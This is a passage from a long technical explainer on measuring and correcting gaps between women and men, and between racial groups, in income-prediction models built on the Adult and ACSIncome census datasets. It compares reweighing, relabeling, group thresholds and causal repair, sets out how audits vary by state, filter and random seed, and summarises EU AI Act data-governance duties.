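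In tests on two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by type of imaging procedure or X-ray view raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse such findings to justify spending less on data about marginalized groups.

For Adult by sex, the evidence suggests that base rates and labels cause more of the gaps than women's share of the rows does. But none of the experiments compared equal and unequal base rates on Adult with the original labels. Ceccon and colleagues changed the base-rate gap by making labels wrong, Brzezinski and colleagues always set it to zero, and Borza and colleagues left it unchanged. Pombal and colleagues varied it, but between invented groups in fraud data. An auditor would still have to run the four versions to measure how much of the gaps the base rates cause.

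### What flipped labels can prove

The relabeling experiments show what happens when labels are wrong in a known way, but not how many of Adult's labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that their test sets are random samples of the original data. If the original labels contain errors against women, those errors also affect the results in the row marked "none".

Real errors are also unlikely to be random. Ceccon and colleagues chose the women to relabel without regard to their jobs or families, and always changed positive labels to negative. In Adult, the likely problem is that a wife may have a positive label because of her husband's income, which raises women's base rate and affects only married women. Relabeling 80% or all of a group's positives is also far more extreme than most survey errors, so the 20% result is more useful.

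Testing on data with the same errors would not reliably expose them. Suppose one in five high-earning women, also chosen at random, had a wrong label in the test set too. The women labeled as high earners would be a representative sample of all high-earning women, so their measured true positive rate would stay at about 40%. The auditor would see the 21-point gap but could easily attribute it to women's lower base rate, which the wrong labels had lowered further. If the errors instead fell mostly on women whom the classifier also misses, such as those in low-paid occupations, the measured rate would be too high and the gap would look smaller than it is.

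Changing the mix of the training data cannot fix labels that systematically misrepresent a group, and Rolf and colleagues point out that choosing the mix that best predicts such labels serves the wrong goal. An auditor who has the dollar incomes from the original survey can avoid some of the guesswork by training the same model on two sets of labels, one based on adjusted gross income and one on each person's own income, and comparing the gaps between groups. Because both measures of income are recorded, the auditor doesn't have to invent label errors.

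## Correcting the data and checking the correction

The common remedies change different things. In the Adult dataset, base rates and labels seem to matter more than women's share of the rows, so a lender who corrects only that share could alter thousands of rows and barely change the gaps between men and women.

| Remedy | What it changes | Problem it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, or resampling by cell | How much each combination of sex and income counts | Unequal base rates |
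| Relabeling | The labels of selected people | Labels that are wrong for one group |
| Oversampling or importance weighting | How much each sex counts | A group's small share |
| Collecting new records | The number of people | A group's small count |
| Causal repair | The rows of people with the same job, education and hours | Links between sex and income that the auditor considers unfair |
| Separate thresholds | The decisions, not the data | Unequal rates, whatever their cause |

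### Reweighing the four cells

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from what a dataset would look like if sex and income were unrelated. Women are 33.2% of Adult and high earners are 23.9%, so without an association 7.9% of the rows, or 3,874, would describe high-earning women. Adult has 1,769. Reweighing gives each row a weight equal to its cell's expected share divided by its actual share:

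$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

| | Rows | Weight | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women above $50,000 | 1,769 | 2.19 | 3,874 |
| Other women | 14,423 | 0.85 | 12,318 |
| Men above $50,000 | 9,918 | 0.79 | 7,813 |
| Other men | 22,732 | 1.09 | 24,837 |

The weighted base rate is 3,874 / 16,192 = 23.9% for women and 7,813 / 32,650 = 23.9% for men. Weighting changes no labels, and the weighted numbers of women, men and high earners equal the original counts. During training, a mistake about a high-earning woman counts 2.8 times as much as one about a high-earning man.

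Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample each cell to its weighted size, for example by drawing 3,874 rows with replacement from the 1,769 high-earning women. In a variant called preferential sampling, they score everyone with a preliminary model, then duplicate or delete the people closest to the borderline between the two labels, because they assume that discrimination affects those cases most.

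### Why selection rates can stay unequal

The weights equalize base rates in the training data but not among real applicants. The earlier classifier, which approves 60% of high earners and 5% of low earners of each sex, would select 18.2% of each sex on the weighted rows. On the unaltered rows, it still selects 11.0% of women and 21.7% of men.

Decision thresholds are another reason. If the classifier can tell the sexes apart, Adult's weights multiply a woman's odds of a positive label by about 2.6 and a man's by 0.72. Keeping a threshold of 0.5 then has the same effect as applying thresholds of 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men to the original scores. Only people whose original scores lie between 0.5 and their group's new threshold get a different decision.

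Reweighing changes decisions only for people whose scores fall between the old and new thresholds, and there may be few of them. In the invented table of calibrated scores, where the base rates are 11% for women and 30% for men, reweighing is equivalent to using thresholds of 0.32 for women and 0.62 for men. Women who score 0.30 just miss the new threshold, and men who score 0.70 still pass. The classifier therefore still selects 6% of women and 26% of men, even though the weighted base rates are equal.

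Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on Adult by splitting the data into ten parts. They trained on nine corrected parts and tested on the remaining unaltered one, repeating this until each part had been the test set. With preferential sampling, a decision tree's gap in selection rates fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. For a classifier that predicts from the seven most similar people, the gap fell from 17.9 to 0.1 points. Reweighing kept accuracy high, but preferential sampling and relabeling generally balanced accuracy and a small gap better.

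The corrections had more effect on classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the training data, such as decision trees. After Kamiran and Calders relabeled the data, letting a nearest-neighbor classifier average over more neighbors increased both its accuracy and its remaining gap. They reported selection rates and overall accuracy but not true positive rates by sex, so the results do not show how many high-earning women benefited.

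### Changing labels

Relabeling goes further than reweighing. Kamiran and Calders rank people with a preliminary model, change the labels of the highest-scoring low-earning women to positive, and change the labels of the same number of the lowest-scoring high-earning men to negative. The number of pairs needed to equalize the base rates is

$$M = \frac{(p_m - p_w)\,n_m\,n_w}{n_m + n_w}$$

For Adult, this is 2,106 pairs, or 8.6% of all labels. More than half of the women with a positive label would then be low earners in the original data. Kamiran and Calders prove that a perfect classifier would lose the same 8.6 points of accuracy if it had to reach demographic parity without changing the total number of approvals.

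In *FAIRLABEL*, Sengamedu and Pham train a model on men only, apply it to women, and change a woman's label to positive if the model predicts a high income for her. An optional second step trains a model on women, applies it to men, and changes some of the men's positive labels to negative. In artificial data with deliberately corrupted labels, their corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. They acknowledge that the method also changes some correct labels.

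Nobody can calculate such a success rate for Adult, because the true labels are unknown. Sengamedu and Pham report a higher disparate impact ratio on Adult after the correction, but their figures for the improvement are inconsistent. A higher ratio would not show that the new labels are more accurate, since relabeling randomly chosen women as high earners would also raise it.

Relabeling is particularly risky in Adult. A model trained on its men learns that married people often have the positive label, so it would probably change many wives' labels to positive. But the label probably reflects a couple's joint income, and nearly half of the wives already have the positive label. If the aim is to predict a person's own earnings, replacing the labels with the personal incomes in the 1994 survey file is better than guessing which labels are wrong.

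### Balancing the numbers of men and women

Importance weighting corrects a group's share of the data instead of its base rate. Each record from group $g$ gets the weight $\gamma_g/\alpha_g$, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the reference population and $\alpha_g$ is its share of the training data. Matching the 1994 workforce, which was 46% women, would give each woman in Adult a weight of 0.46 / 0.332 = 1.39 and each man a weight of 0.81. Weights of 1.51 for women and 0.75 for men would make the sexes count equally.

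| | Original rows | Weight | Weighted rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women above $50,000 | 1,769 | 1.51 | 2,668 |
| Other women | 14,423 | 1.51 | 21,753 |
| Men above $50,000 | 9,918 | 0.75 | 7,418 |
| Other men | 22,732 | 0.75 | 17,003 |

Women and men now each account for 24,421 weighted rows, but their base rates are still 10.9% and 30.4%. Every woman has the same weight, so the proportion of high earners among women cannot change. Reweighing by cell equalizes the base rates but leaves women at a third of the data.

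An auditor can correct for both the label–attribute association and the uneven group sizes by multiplying the two sets of weights. A high-earning woman would then have a weight of 3.30 and a high-earning man 0.59. Any wrong labels among the 1,769 high-earning women would also count for more.

Rolf and colleagues note that importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the average error in the reference population, but the estimate can be very imprecise if a group is scarce. Suppose a group is 20% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 training records. Each of the ten records gets a weight of 20, so one unusual person can noticeably change the model. The sampling error in the group's contribution to the estimate is about 4.5 times as large as it would be with 200 records. Rolf and colleagues prove that when a group needs an unusually large weight, a designer could estimate the same average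 error with less variance by collecting more of the group's records and weighting each one less.

In their experiments, weighting helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved. Weighting made little difference on the Adult dataset and increased the error on book reviews.

Oversampling copies rows from the smaller group at random until the group reaches the desired size. Its effect is similar to weighting, and it has the same limitation: a copy of a woman's record adds no information about other women. A flexible model may memorize the copies. The auditor should set the test rows aside before copying anything, since a person who appears in both the training and test sets makes the model look more accurate than it is.

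### Collecting new records

Adding new records is the only remedy in the table that adds information about a group, yet few researchers study it. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of fairness corrections to data. Thirty-five refined existing records, by methods such as weighting, resampling, relabeling or generating artificial rows. Only six added new information to a dataset, and none combined the two approaches.

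Deck and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer repairs because collecting data costs more and its benefits are hard to predict. They add that the only way to tell whether more diverse data would help is to systematically add or withhold some of it. The review covers published research, so it does not show how often companies collect more data to fix an unfair model.

Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a group for data collection can also subject it to undue surveillance or bypass its consent.

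The most useful extra records for Adult are those of the working wives whom the income filter appears to have removed. The 1994 survey file should contain these records, including the women's personal incomes. Rebuilding the dataset with a filter and label based on personal income would add records of real women, whereas weighting only gives more influence to the women still in the data. If the file has more women than the model needs, the scaling law from the discussion of group sizes can suggest a rough mix of men and women.

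### Repairing only the unfair links

Reweighing removes the whole association between sex and income, even the part that legitimate differences may explain. Researchers who use causal methods object that this can treat a fair process as unfair. A standard example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of their applicants, and within departments there was a slight bias in women's favor.

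*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) therefore asks the user to divide the features into admissible and inadmissible ones. Sex is allowed to influence the outcome through an admissible feature, such as the choice of department, but not through an inadmissible one. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) states that this division expresses social norms and values and has to come from the user. However, the user does not need a full diagram of which features cause which.

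For Adult, they treated hours, occupation, age and education as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. They then added and deleted training rows so that the income label was independent of sex and marital status among people with the same admissible features.

The simplest version of the repair works like reweighing within each such set of people. Suppose 100 married men and 40 unmarried women share the same age, job, education and hours, and 60 of the men and 10 of the women are high earners. Overall, 70 of the 140 people (50%) are high earners. The repaired data would have 50 high earners among the men and 20 among the women. In a more elaborate version, a program searches for the smallest set of insertions and deletions that achieves independence.

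The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the repaired data and tested them on unrepaired rows. They measured bias by the odds ratio between men and women with the same admissible features, and all the repairs reduced bias. A partial repair, which enforced independence only approximately, removed almost half of the bias and lowered accuracy by 1%. Dropping sex and marital status reduced bias about as well as the repairs but gave much lower accuracy. The remaining bias generally favored women, the reverse of the original direction, though in most cases it was not statistically significant.

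These results depend on the choice of admissible features. If occupation is admissible, the repair leaves in place any effect of steering women into lower-paid jobs. Salimi and colleagues made marital status inadmissible partly because Adult's label reports household income for married people. The repair weakens the link between marriage and income but cannot recover what each spouse earned, so it is a poor substitute for better labels.

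### Leaving the data alone

A lender can also train a model on the original data and then use a different threshold for each group. Kamiran and Calders found on Adult that this reduces accuracy less than changing predictions at random within each group. The lender can use the model's scores to change the least certain decisions first.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this approach with more elaborate methods by training about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five of these, including ACSIncome, came from the American Community Survey. In each setting, they combined four standard algorithms with five fairness methods, tried 50 configurations of each combination, and selected the model with the most accurate scores. They then set separate thresholds for each racial group so that this model met equalized odds, either exactly or within a chosen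 tolerance. At every tolerance, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, allowing for sampling error.

Earlier comparisons often favored the elaborate methods because they required exact equality from separate thresholds but only approximate equality from the elaborate methods, which also sometimes started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt removed the advantage of a better starting model by choosing new thresholds for each fairness-corrected model based on accuracy alone, which revealed how good its underlying scores were. The result also fits an older theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro, by which adjusting a model's thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates if its scores are close to the best possible.

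The study covers equalized odds across racial groups, and its two data-correction methods recode features. It does not include reweighing, relabeling or the Adult dataset. It is strong evidence that a lender who wants equal error rates on survey data should try separate thresholds for each group first, but it does not show whether they work better than reweighing for demographic parity between the sexes. Reweighing often has an effect similar to shifting thresholds, so a large advantage for either would be surprising.

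Unlike correcting the training data, using separate thresholds requires the lender to know each applicant's sex and use it in the decision. Kamiran and Calders wanted classifiers that use sex only in training, because treating people differently by sex can be hard to defend legally. They cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars creditors from discriminating by sex or marital status. A lender who cannot lawfully use separate thresholds may still be able to correct the training data, but would need legal advice on that too.

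### Who gains and who loses

After any correction, the auditor should test the new model on unaltered rows and compare each group's selection rate, true and false positive rates, and accuracy with their values before the correction. The gap may shrink because women do better, men do worse, or both. The next table shows three ways of reaching equal opportunity, using the invented calibrated scores for 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

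| | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 44% | 69% | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Raise women to the men's rate | 69% | 69% | 71.7% | 85.6% |
| Meet at 60% | 60% | 60% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Lower men to the women's rate | 44% | 44% | 92.6% | 81.2% |

All three corrections reduce the gap to zero, so an auditor who reported only the gap would give them the same result. Lowering the men's rate helps no woman and denies loans to 77 more high-earning men. Raising the women's rate to 69% helps 28 high-earning women, but the lender would have to randomly approve about 205 women with a score of 0.05, nearly all of them low earners. Setting both rates to 60% helps 18 high-earning women and denies loans to 28 more high-earning men.

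Cruz and Hardt point out that requiring exactly equal odds can also force every group except one below its best achievable accuracy, because the lender has to make some decisions at random. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points made random decisions unnecessary. The margin of error on Adult's gap in true positive rates is about four points, so an auditor using its test set could hardly tell exact equality from a five-point gap.

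The auditor should also check the gaps that the correction did not target. Reweighing is meant to equalize selection rates. If it does so on Adult, high-earning women may have a higher true positive rate than high-earning men.

### Testing against labels that may be wrong

These checks compare predictions with recorded labels, which is a problem if the auditor corrected the data because the labels seemed biased. In the earlier example, the survey wrongly recorded one in five high-earning women as low earners. A perfect classifier would identify these women as high earners, but the test would count 442 false positives. Its measured accuracy for women would be 97.3%, compared with 100% for a model that reproduced the survey's errors.

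Kamiran and Calders concede that it is debatable to insist on accuracy when the labels come from a biased process. They still use the recorded labels because any alternative requires assumptions about whose labels are wrong, and would favor correction methods that make the same assumptions. For example, if a team relabels the test set with the same rule it used on the training set, its correction will look accurate even if the rule is wrong.

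Sengamedu and Pham worry that judging models by biased labels can pass the bias on to later decisions. They therefore propose correcting the labels before measuring performance, which works only if the corrections are mostly right.

Kamiran and Calders have the stronger case when the recorded labels are the only evidence. But an auditor of Adult also has incomes in dollars, from the reconstruction by Ding and colleagues, and can test the same predictions against both the recorded labels and labels based on each person's own income. If a correction helps high-earning women on both sets of labels, the dispute over labels does not affect the conclusion. If it helps them only on the recorded labels, it may be fitting the model to the joint incomes of married couples.

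## Repeating the audit on other samples and reporting it

An audit of Adult covers one survey year, one income cut-off and one set of filters. A correction that narrows the gap between women and men on Adult may fail on next year's applicants or in another state. An auditor can check this with the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year and which they are legally required to answer. Ding and colleagues divided its records into a separate dataset for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets for each prediction task.

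### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosted decision tree on each state's ACSIncome records and applied three corrections for demographic parity. Recoding the data reduced the gap in selection rates by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting separate thresholds for each racial group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

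They then tested each state's model on the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap between racial groups could each rise or fall unpredictably. Thresholds that equalized selection rates in one state often failed to do so in another.

Different base rates are enough to cause this. In the invented example below, a lender sets thresholds in state A and uses them in state B. In both states, the true and false positive rates are 60% and 10% for white applicants and 72% and 16% for Black applicants.

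| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, base rate | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| State A, selection rate | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| State B, base rate | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| State B, selection rate | 30% | 24.4% | 5.6 points |

The model has the same error rates in both states, but the lender satisfies demographic parity only in state A. In practice, the error rates would probably differ too, because jobs and education predict income differently from place to place.

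A lender operating nationwide must also decide whether to correct one national model or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches at the national level, measuring the gap as the selection rate for white people minus the rate for Black people.

| | National model, accuracy | National model, gap | State models, accuracy | State models, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
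| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Recoded data | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

State models were about a point more accurate in every row, and recoding worked better with them. Individual states can have larger gaps than the national gap of 0.3 points, since a gap in Ohio can offset an opposite gap in Georgia. An auditor should therefore report the gaps for the places where the lender will use the model.

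### From one year to another

Results were steadier over time. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant. The same was true after each of the three corrections, so a model that met demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018.

They do not explain why time matters less than place. One plausible reason is that the national mix of jobs, ages and races changes little in four years, while two states can differ greatly in any year. The four years also included no recession, so they are a mild test of the effect of time.

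All of these results concern race. An auditor who wants to know whether a gap between women and men carries over has to rerun the tests by sex. This is fairly easy with folktables, the free software that Ding and colleagues released with the data.

### The same survey with a different filter

Two researchers can use the same survey, state, year and cut-off and still get very different base rates. Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022), in *Smallset Timelines*, prepared 2015 survey data from California in several ways. One version used the standard ACSIncome filter, which resembles Adult's and keeps only people who worked and had an income above $100. Another dropped those conditions, on the grounds that people without work are also valid cases for predicting income. Both versions used a cut-off of $36,000, the median income under the standard filter.

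| California, 2015 | Standard filter | Without the work and income conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 187,475 | 299,619 |
| Women's share | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Women above $36,000 | 43.8% | 29.4% |

The looser filter adds about 65,500 women. Based on the two percentages, only about one in ten of them has an income above $36,000. Including them lowers women's base rate by 14 points, although no woman's income has changed, and raises women's share of the data.

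Lucchesi and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data from California, Connecticut and Utah under four combinations of filter and income cut-off. The gap in selection rates between women and men differed significantly across the combinations in California but not in the other two states. In Utah, the gap in true positive rates differed significantly under the standard filter and a $50,000 cut-off. In Connecticut, neither gap changed much. A filter's effect in one state does not reliably predict its effect in another, so the auditor has to try the alternatives.

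Their remedy is a Smallset Timeline, a small picture of the data preparation. It shows 5 to 15 rows of the dataset at successive stages, with colors marking the values that each step adds, changes or deletes, and a caption explaining why. Their software produces it from comments the researcher adds to the preparation code. A timeline for Adult could show the $100 income condition removing a working wife's row, which is not apparent from the usual one-line description of the filter.

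### Random seeds

The measured gap can change even when the data stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on ACSIncome and compared women with men. Training starts from random internal weights and passes through the rows hundreds of times, in a new random order each time. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the row orders.

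One study trained a model 50 times in each of three settings, varying the starting weights, the order of the rows, or both, and recorded the average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. This average differed little between runs when only the starting weights varied, but when only the row order varied, it differed as much as when both did. It also jumped from one pass over the data to the next within a single run, while the model's overall performance stayed fairly stable.

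High-earning women, the smallest of the four groups by sex and income, accounted for much of the movement. After the model's accuracy had settled, the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other group.

Changing the order of the training rows is another way to manipulate an audit. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the same data, arranged so that the last batches contained as many high-earning as low-earning women. This narrowed the gap about as much as standard corrections did. Ending with three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap. Overall performance changed little either way. A developer could also train many models and report only the one with the smallest gap.

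Reporting the spread over several runs makes it harder to pick a favorable run unnoticed. This need not require training the model many times, because the gaps across passes 100 to 300 of a single run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. An auditor can save the model after each pass and test all the saved versions.

This finding applies to models that learn in repeated passes. A logistic regression fitted until it stops changing gives practically the same result whatever the order of the rows, but its gaps between groups still depend on which rows fall into the training and test sets. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) drew samples of 1,000 rows from standard datasets 10,000 times and retrained a model each time. They also trained one model and redrew only the rows used to test it. The fairness measures varied widely both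 times. This is unsurprising for Adult, because 1,000 rows include about 36 high-earning women, which gives their true positive rate a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can account for these sources of variation only if researchers describe what they did. For *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) checked 280 experiments in 142 papers, using the text, supplements and any code they could find.

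| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| The label | Not enough information in 16% of prediction experiments |
| The protected attribute | Not enough information in 9% |
| The features | Not enough information in 37%, and only a guess possible in another 13% |
| Code for the analysis | Available for 39% of all experiments |

One survey examined how papers handle small groups in COMPAS, a criminal reoffending dataset with six race categories. Of 59 papers with enough detail, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept all six. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the paper that kept all six.

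Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do this partly because methods and comparisons are simpler with two groups. They accept that results for small groups are unstable and that this has no easy fix. But they want researchers to report the uncertainty instead of removing people from the data, since research practices can spread to real systems.

Some protected attributes are missing from the datasets before anything is deleted. None of the 36 datasets in the survey records religion, although every anti-discrimination law and charter that Simson and colleagues reviewed protects it. Three datasets include information on disability or health, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute.

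Simson and colleagues also tested how much undocumented choices in preparing data matter, using data on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine papers had prepared these data in seven different ways, with different file versions, protected attributes and age bands. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04. The fairest model under one preparation could therefore be among the least fair under another.

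The papers in the main survey date from 2021 or earlier. A smaller check of work from 2023 found mostly the same habits, except that researchers had quickly adopted the American Community Survey data. The main survey does not give separate counts for Adult, but Adult offers just as many choices. A researcher may keep or delete incomplete rows, the survey weight, the sex column, the relationship column and the capital gains columns, and may or may not merge the small race categories. Those six decisions alone produce 64 possible versions of the Adult dataset.

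### When the protected attribute is missing

Adult includes everyone's sex, but a real lender may not know it for many applicants. If sex is missing at random, the auditor loses only precision. With sex missing for half of Adult's test rows, about 295 high-earning women would remain, and the margin of error on their true positive rate would grow from 4.0 to 5.7 percentage points.

When records are not missing at random, they can distort the result. Suppose the invented classifier from the opening section approves 50% of high-earning women and 65% of high-earning men, and the lender knows the sex of everyone it approved but only half of those it refused. Among applicants with a known sex, the true positive rates would be 67% for women and 79% for men. The auditor would overestimate both rates and report a gap of 12 points instead of 15.

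Missing labels could also lead an audit to recommend the wrong correction, a problem Tomar (2025) studied in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* He used four American Community Survey tasks, including ACSIncome, to compare ordinary training with four corrections, among them reweighing and separate thresholds. He hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the corrections but kept them for measuring the results.

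Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the complete audit with another seed and no labels hidden changed it more often, in 53.8%. With all labels hidden, the recommendation changed in 60.2%. In that case, reweighing had no labels to use and produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models as one reduced the 60.2% to 43.7%.

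Tomar points out that each new seed also drew new rows, whereas hiding labels did not, so the 53.8% includes more sources of variation and a stricter baseline would be lower. The experiment shows that a published percentage needs a baseline from the same audit, but it does not show that a lender can audit itself without complete labels, because he always used them to measure the gaps.

Tomar's results for separate thresholds also look worse than those of Cruz and Hardt, who found that adjusting the thresholds of a good model matched or beat more elaborate methods. In Tomar's audit, thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. Part of the difference arises because he chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, while the other methods maximized ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Cruz and Hardt also selected the most accurate underlying model and allowed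 small gaps to remain.

The loss was about as large for the whole population as for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar calls this "levelling down", meaning that the gap shrinks because the model gets worse for everyone.

### Language models and census rows

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can classify a census row with few or no labeled examples. The user describes the row in words, may add several labeled rows, and asks whether the person's income is above $50,000.

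An audit of the dataset misses much of what could make these predictions unfair. Whatever the model associates with women, wives or clerical work comes mainly from its training text, which the auditor usually cannot inspect. Reweighing or relabeling Adult's rows would have no effect, because nobody trains the model on them. If the user adds eight random Adult rows as examples, there is about a 74% chance that none describes a high-earning woman, so the choice of examples is another source of variation in the predictions.

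The training text may also include rows from Adult, which has been on the public internet since 1996. A model that has memorized their labels would look more accurate than it would be on new applicants.

The fairness measures still work because they require only predictions and labels. An auditor can compute each group's rates on survey records released after the model's training cutoff, and repeat the test with different wording and examples. To check whether the model uses sex directly, the auditor can also change both "female" to "male" and "wife" to "husband" in each row and count how many predictions change.

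### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act turns parts of such an audit into an obligation for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. Under the text of Article 10 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they must manage their data in a way that covers several of the steps described here:

- the origin of the data and the way people collected them
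- preparation steps such as labeling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- whether the data are available in suitable quantity and quality
- possible biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination

The developer must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Under the third item, a lender that trained on Adult would need to state that the label very likely reflects a married couple's joint income.

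Training and test data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), slides by a member of the European committee drafting technical standards for the Act. Article 10 sets no minimum share or count for any group, but it does require developers to consider the geographical setting in which they intend people to use the system. Differences between US states show why the setting matters.

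Auditing by race is also legally harder in the EU, where data protection law generally prohibits processing data on race, religion or health. Sex is not one of these special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to it. The AI Act, now in Article 4a, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The first condition in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A lender could argue that it cannot learn from synthetic records how its own model treats its own applicants.

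These rules changed in 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator. Two of its changes affect bias audits:

- The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the need to have standards ready as a reason for the delay.
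- The exception for sensitive data used to cover only high-risk systems and now covers all AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers kept the stricter wording, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

New York City has had a narrower rule in force since 2023. Local Law 144, as Tomar describes it, requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The implementing rules let auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. Under those rules, an audit of Adult's complete rows could omit Asian and Pacific Islander women, who make up about 1%.

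### A filled-in report for Adult

Fabris and colleagues wrote a datasheet and a "nutrition label" for Adult after its release. A datasheet is a standard form with more than fifty questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, preparation, uses, distribution and maintenance. The nutrition label summarizes the columns numerically. The example below fills in the datasheet's headings with the findings of an audit by sex.

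| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Becker and Kohavi released Adult in 1996 for comparing prediction methods. The audit uses it as a stand-in for credit scoring. |
| Contents | 48,842 people, 33.2% of them women, against 46% of the 1994 workforce. 1,769 women and 9,918 men have the positive label. |
| Collection | March 1994 Current Population Survey, with incomes for 1993. |
| Filter | Age above 16, adjusted gross income above $100, survey weight above 1, hours above 0. The income condition probably removed many working wives. |
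| Label | Adjusted gross income above $50,000, very likely the joint income of married couples. |
| Proxies | The other columns predict sex with an AUC of 0.93. |
| Preparation for the test | The 32,561 rows of the training file, including incomplete ones. 80% for training, 20% for testing, no sex column. |
| Uses | Comparing methods. Unsuitable for studying pay discrimination or for deciding real loans. |
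| Distribution | Two files from UCI. Labels in the test file end with a period. |
| Alternatives | The reconstruction with incomes in dollars, and ACSIncome. |

The table below gives a rate for each group, with a margin of error where available. It uses the random forest of Chen and colleagues, who measured the error rates. The selection rates, precision and accuracy follow from those error rates and the base rates.

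| | Women | Men | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10.9% | 30.6% | 19.6 points |
| Selection rate | 9% | 26% | 17 points |
| True positive rate | 55.2% ± 6.4 | 61.2% ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 6.9 points |
| False positive rate | 3.3% ± 0.8 | 11.1% ± 1.1 | 7.8 ± 1.4 points |
| Precision | 67% | 71% | 4 points |
| Accuracy | 92% | 80% | −12 points |

An auditor can split the selection-rate gap as with the invented classifier. About 10 of the 17 points come from the difference in base rates and 7 from the difference in error rates. The gap in true positive rates is smaller than its margin of error, so the report should call it uncertain rather than absent.

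Tomar recommends that an audit comparing corrections list every method considered, the rule for choosing among them, and how often the choice changes when the auditor reruns everything with different seeds. He also recommends reporting gaps for combinations of race and sex, and the accuracy for the worst-off group alongside overall accuracy. For American Indian women and women in the "Other" race category, the entry for the Adult dataset would be "too few to judge" and would include their counts.

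A last entry lists the remaining checks, which in this example are the same model with labels based on personal income, two or three other cut-offs, the four versions of the training set, repeated runs with different seeds, and ACSIncome data by sex for the states where the lender operates. The Data Bias Profile would fit under the dataset's contents. Simson and colleagues also advise publishing all the preparation code, even when the prepared file is available, because readers often cannot tell from the file alone how it was made.
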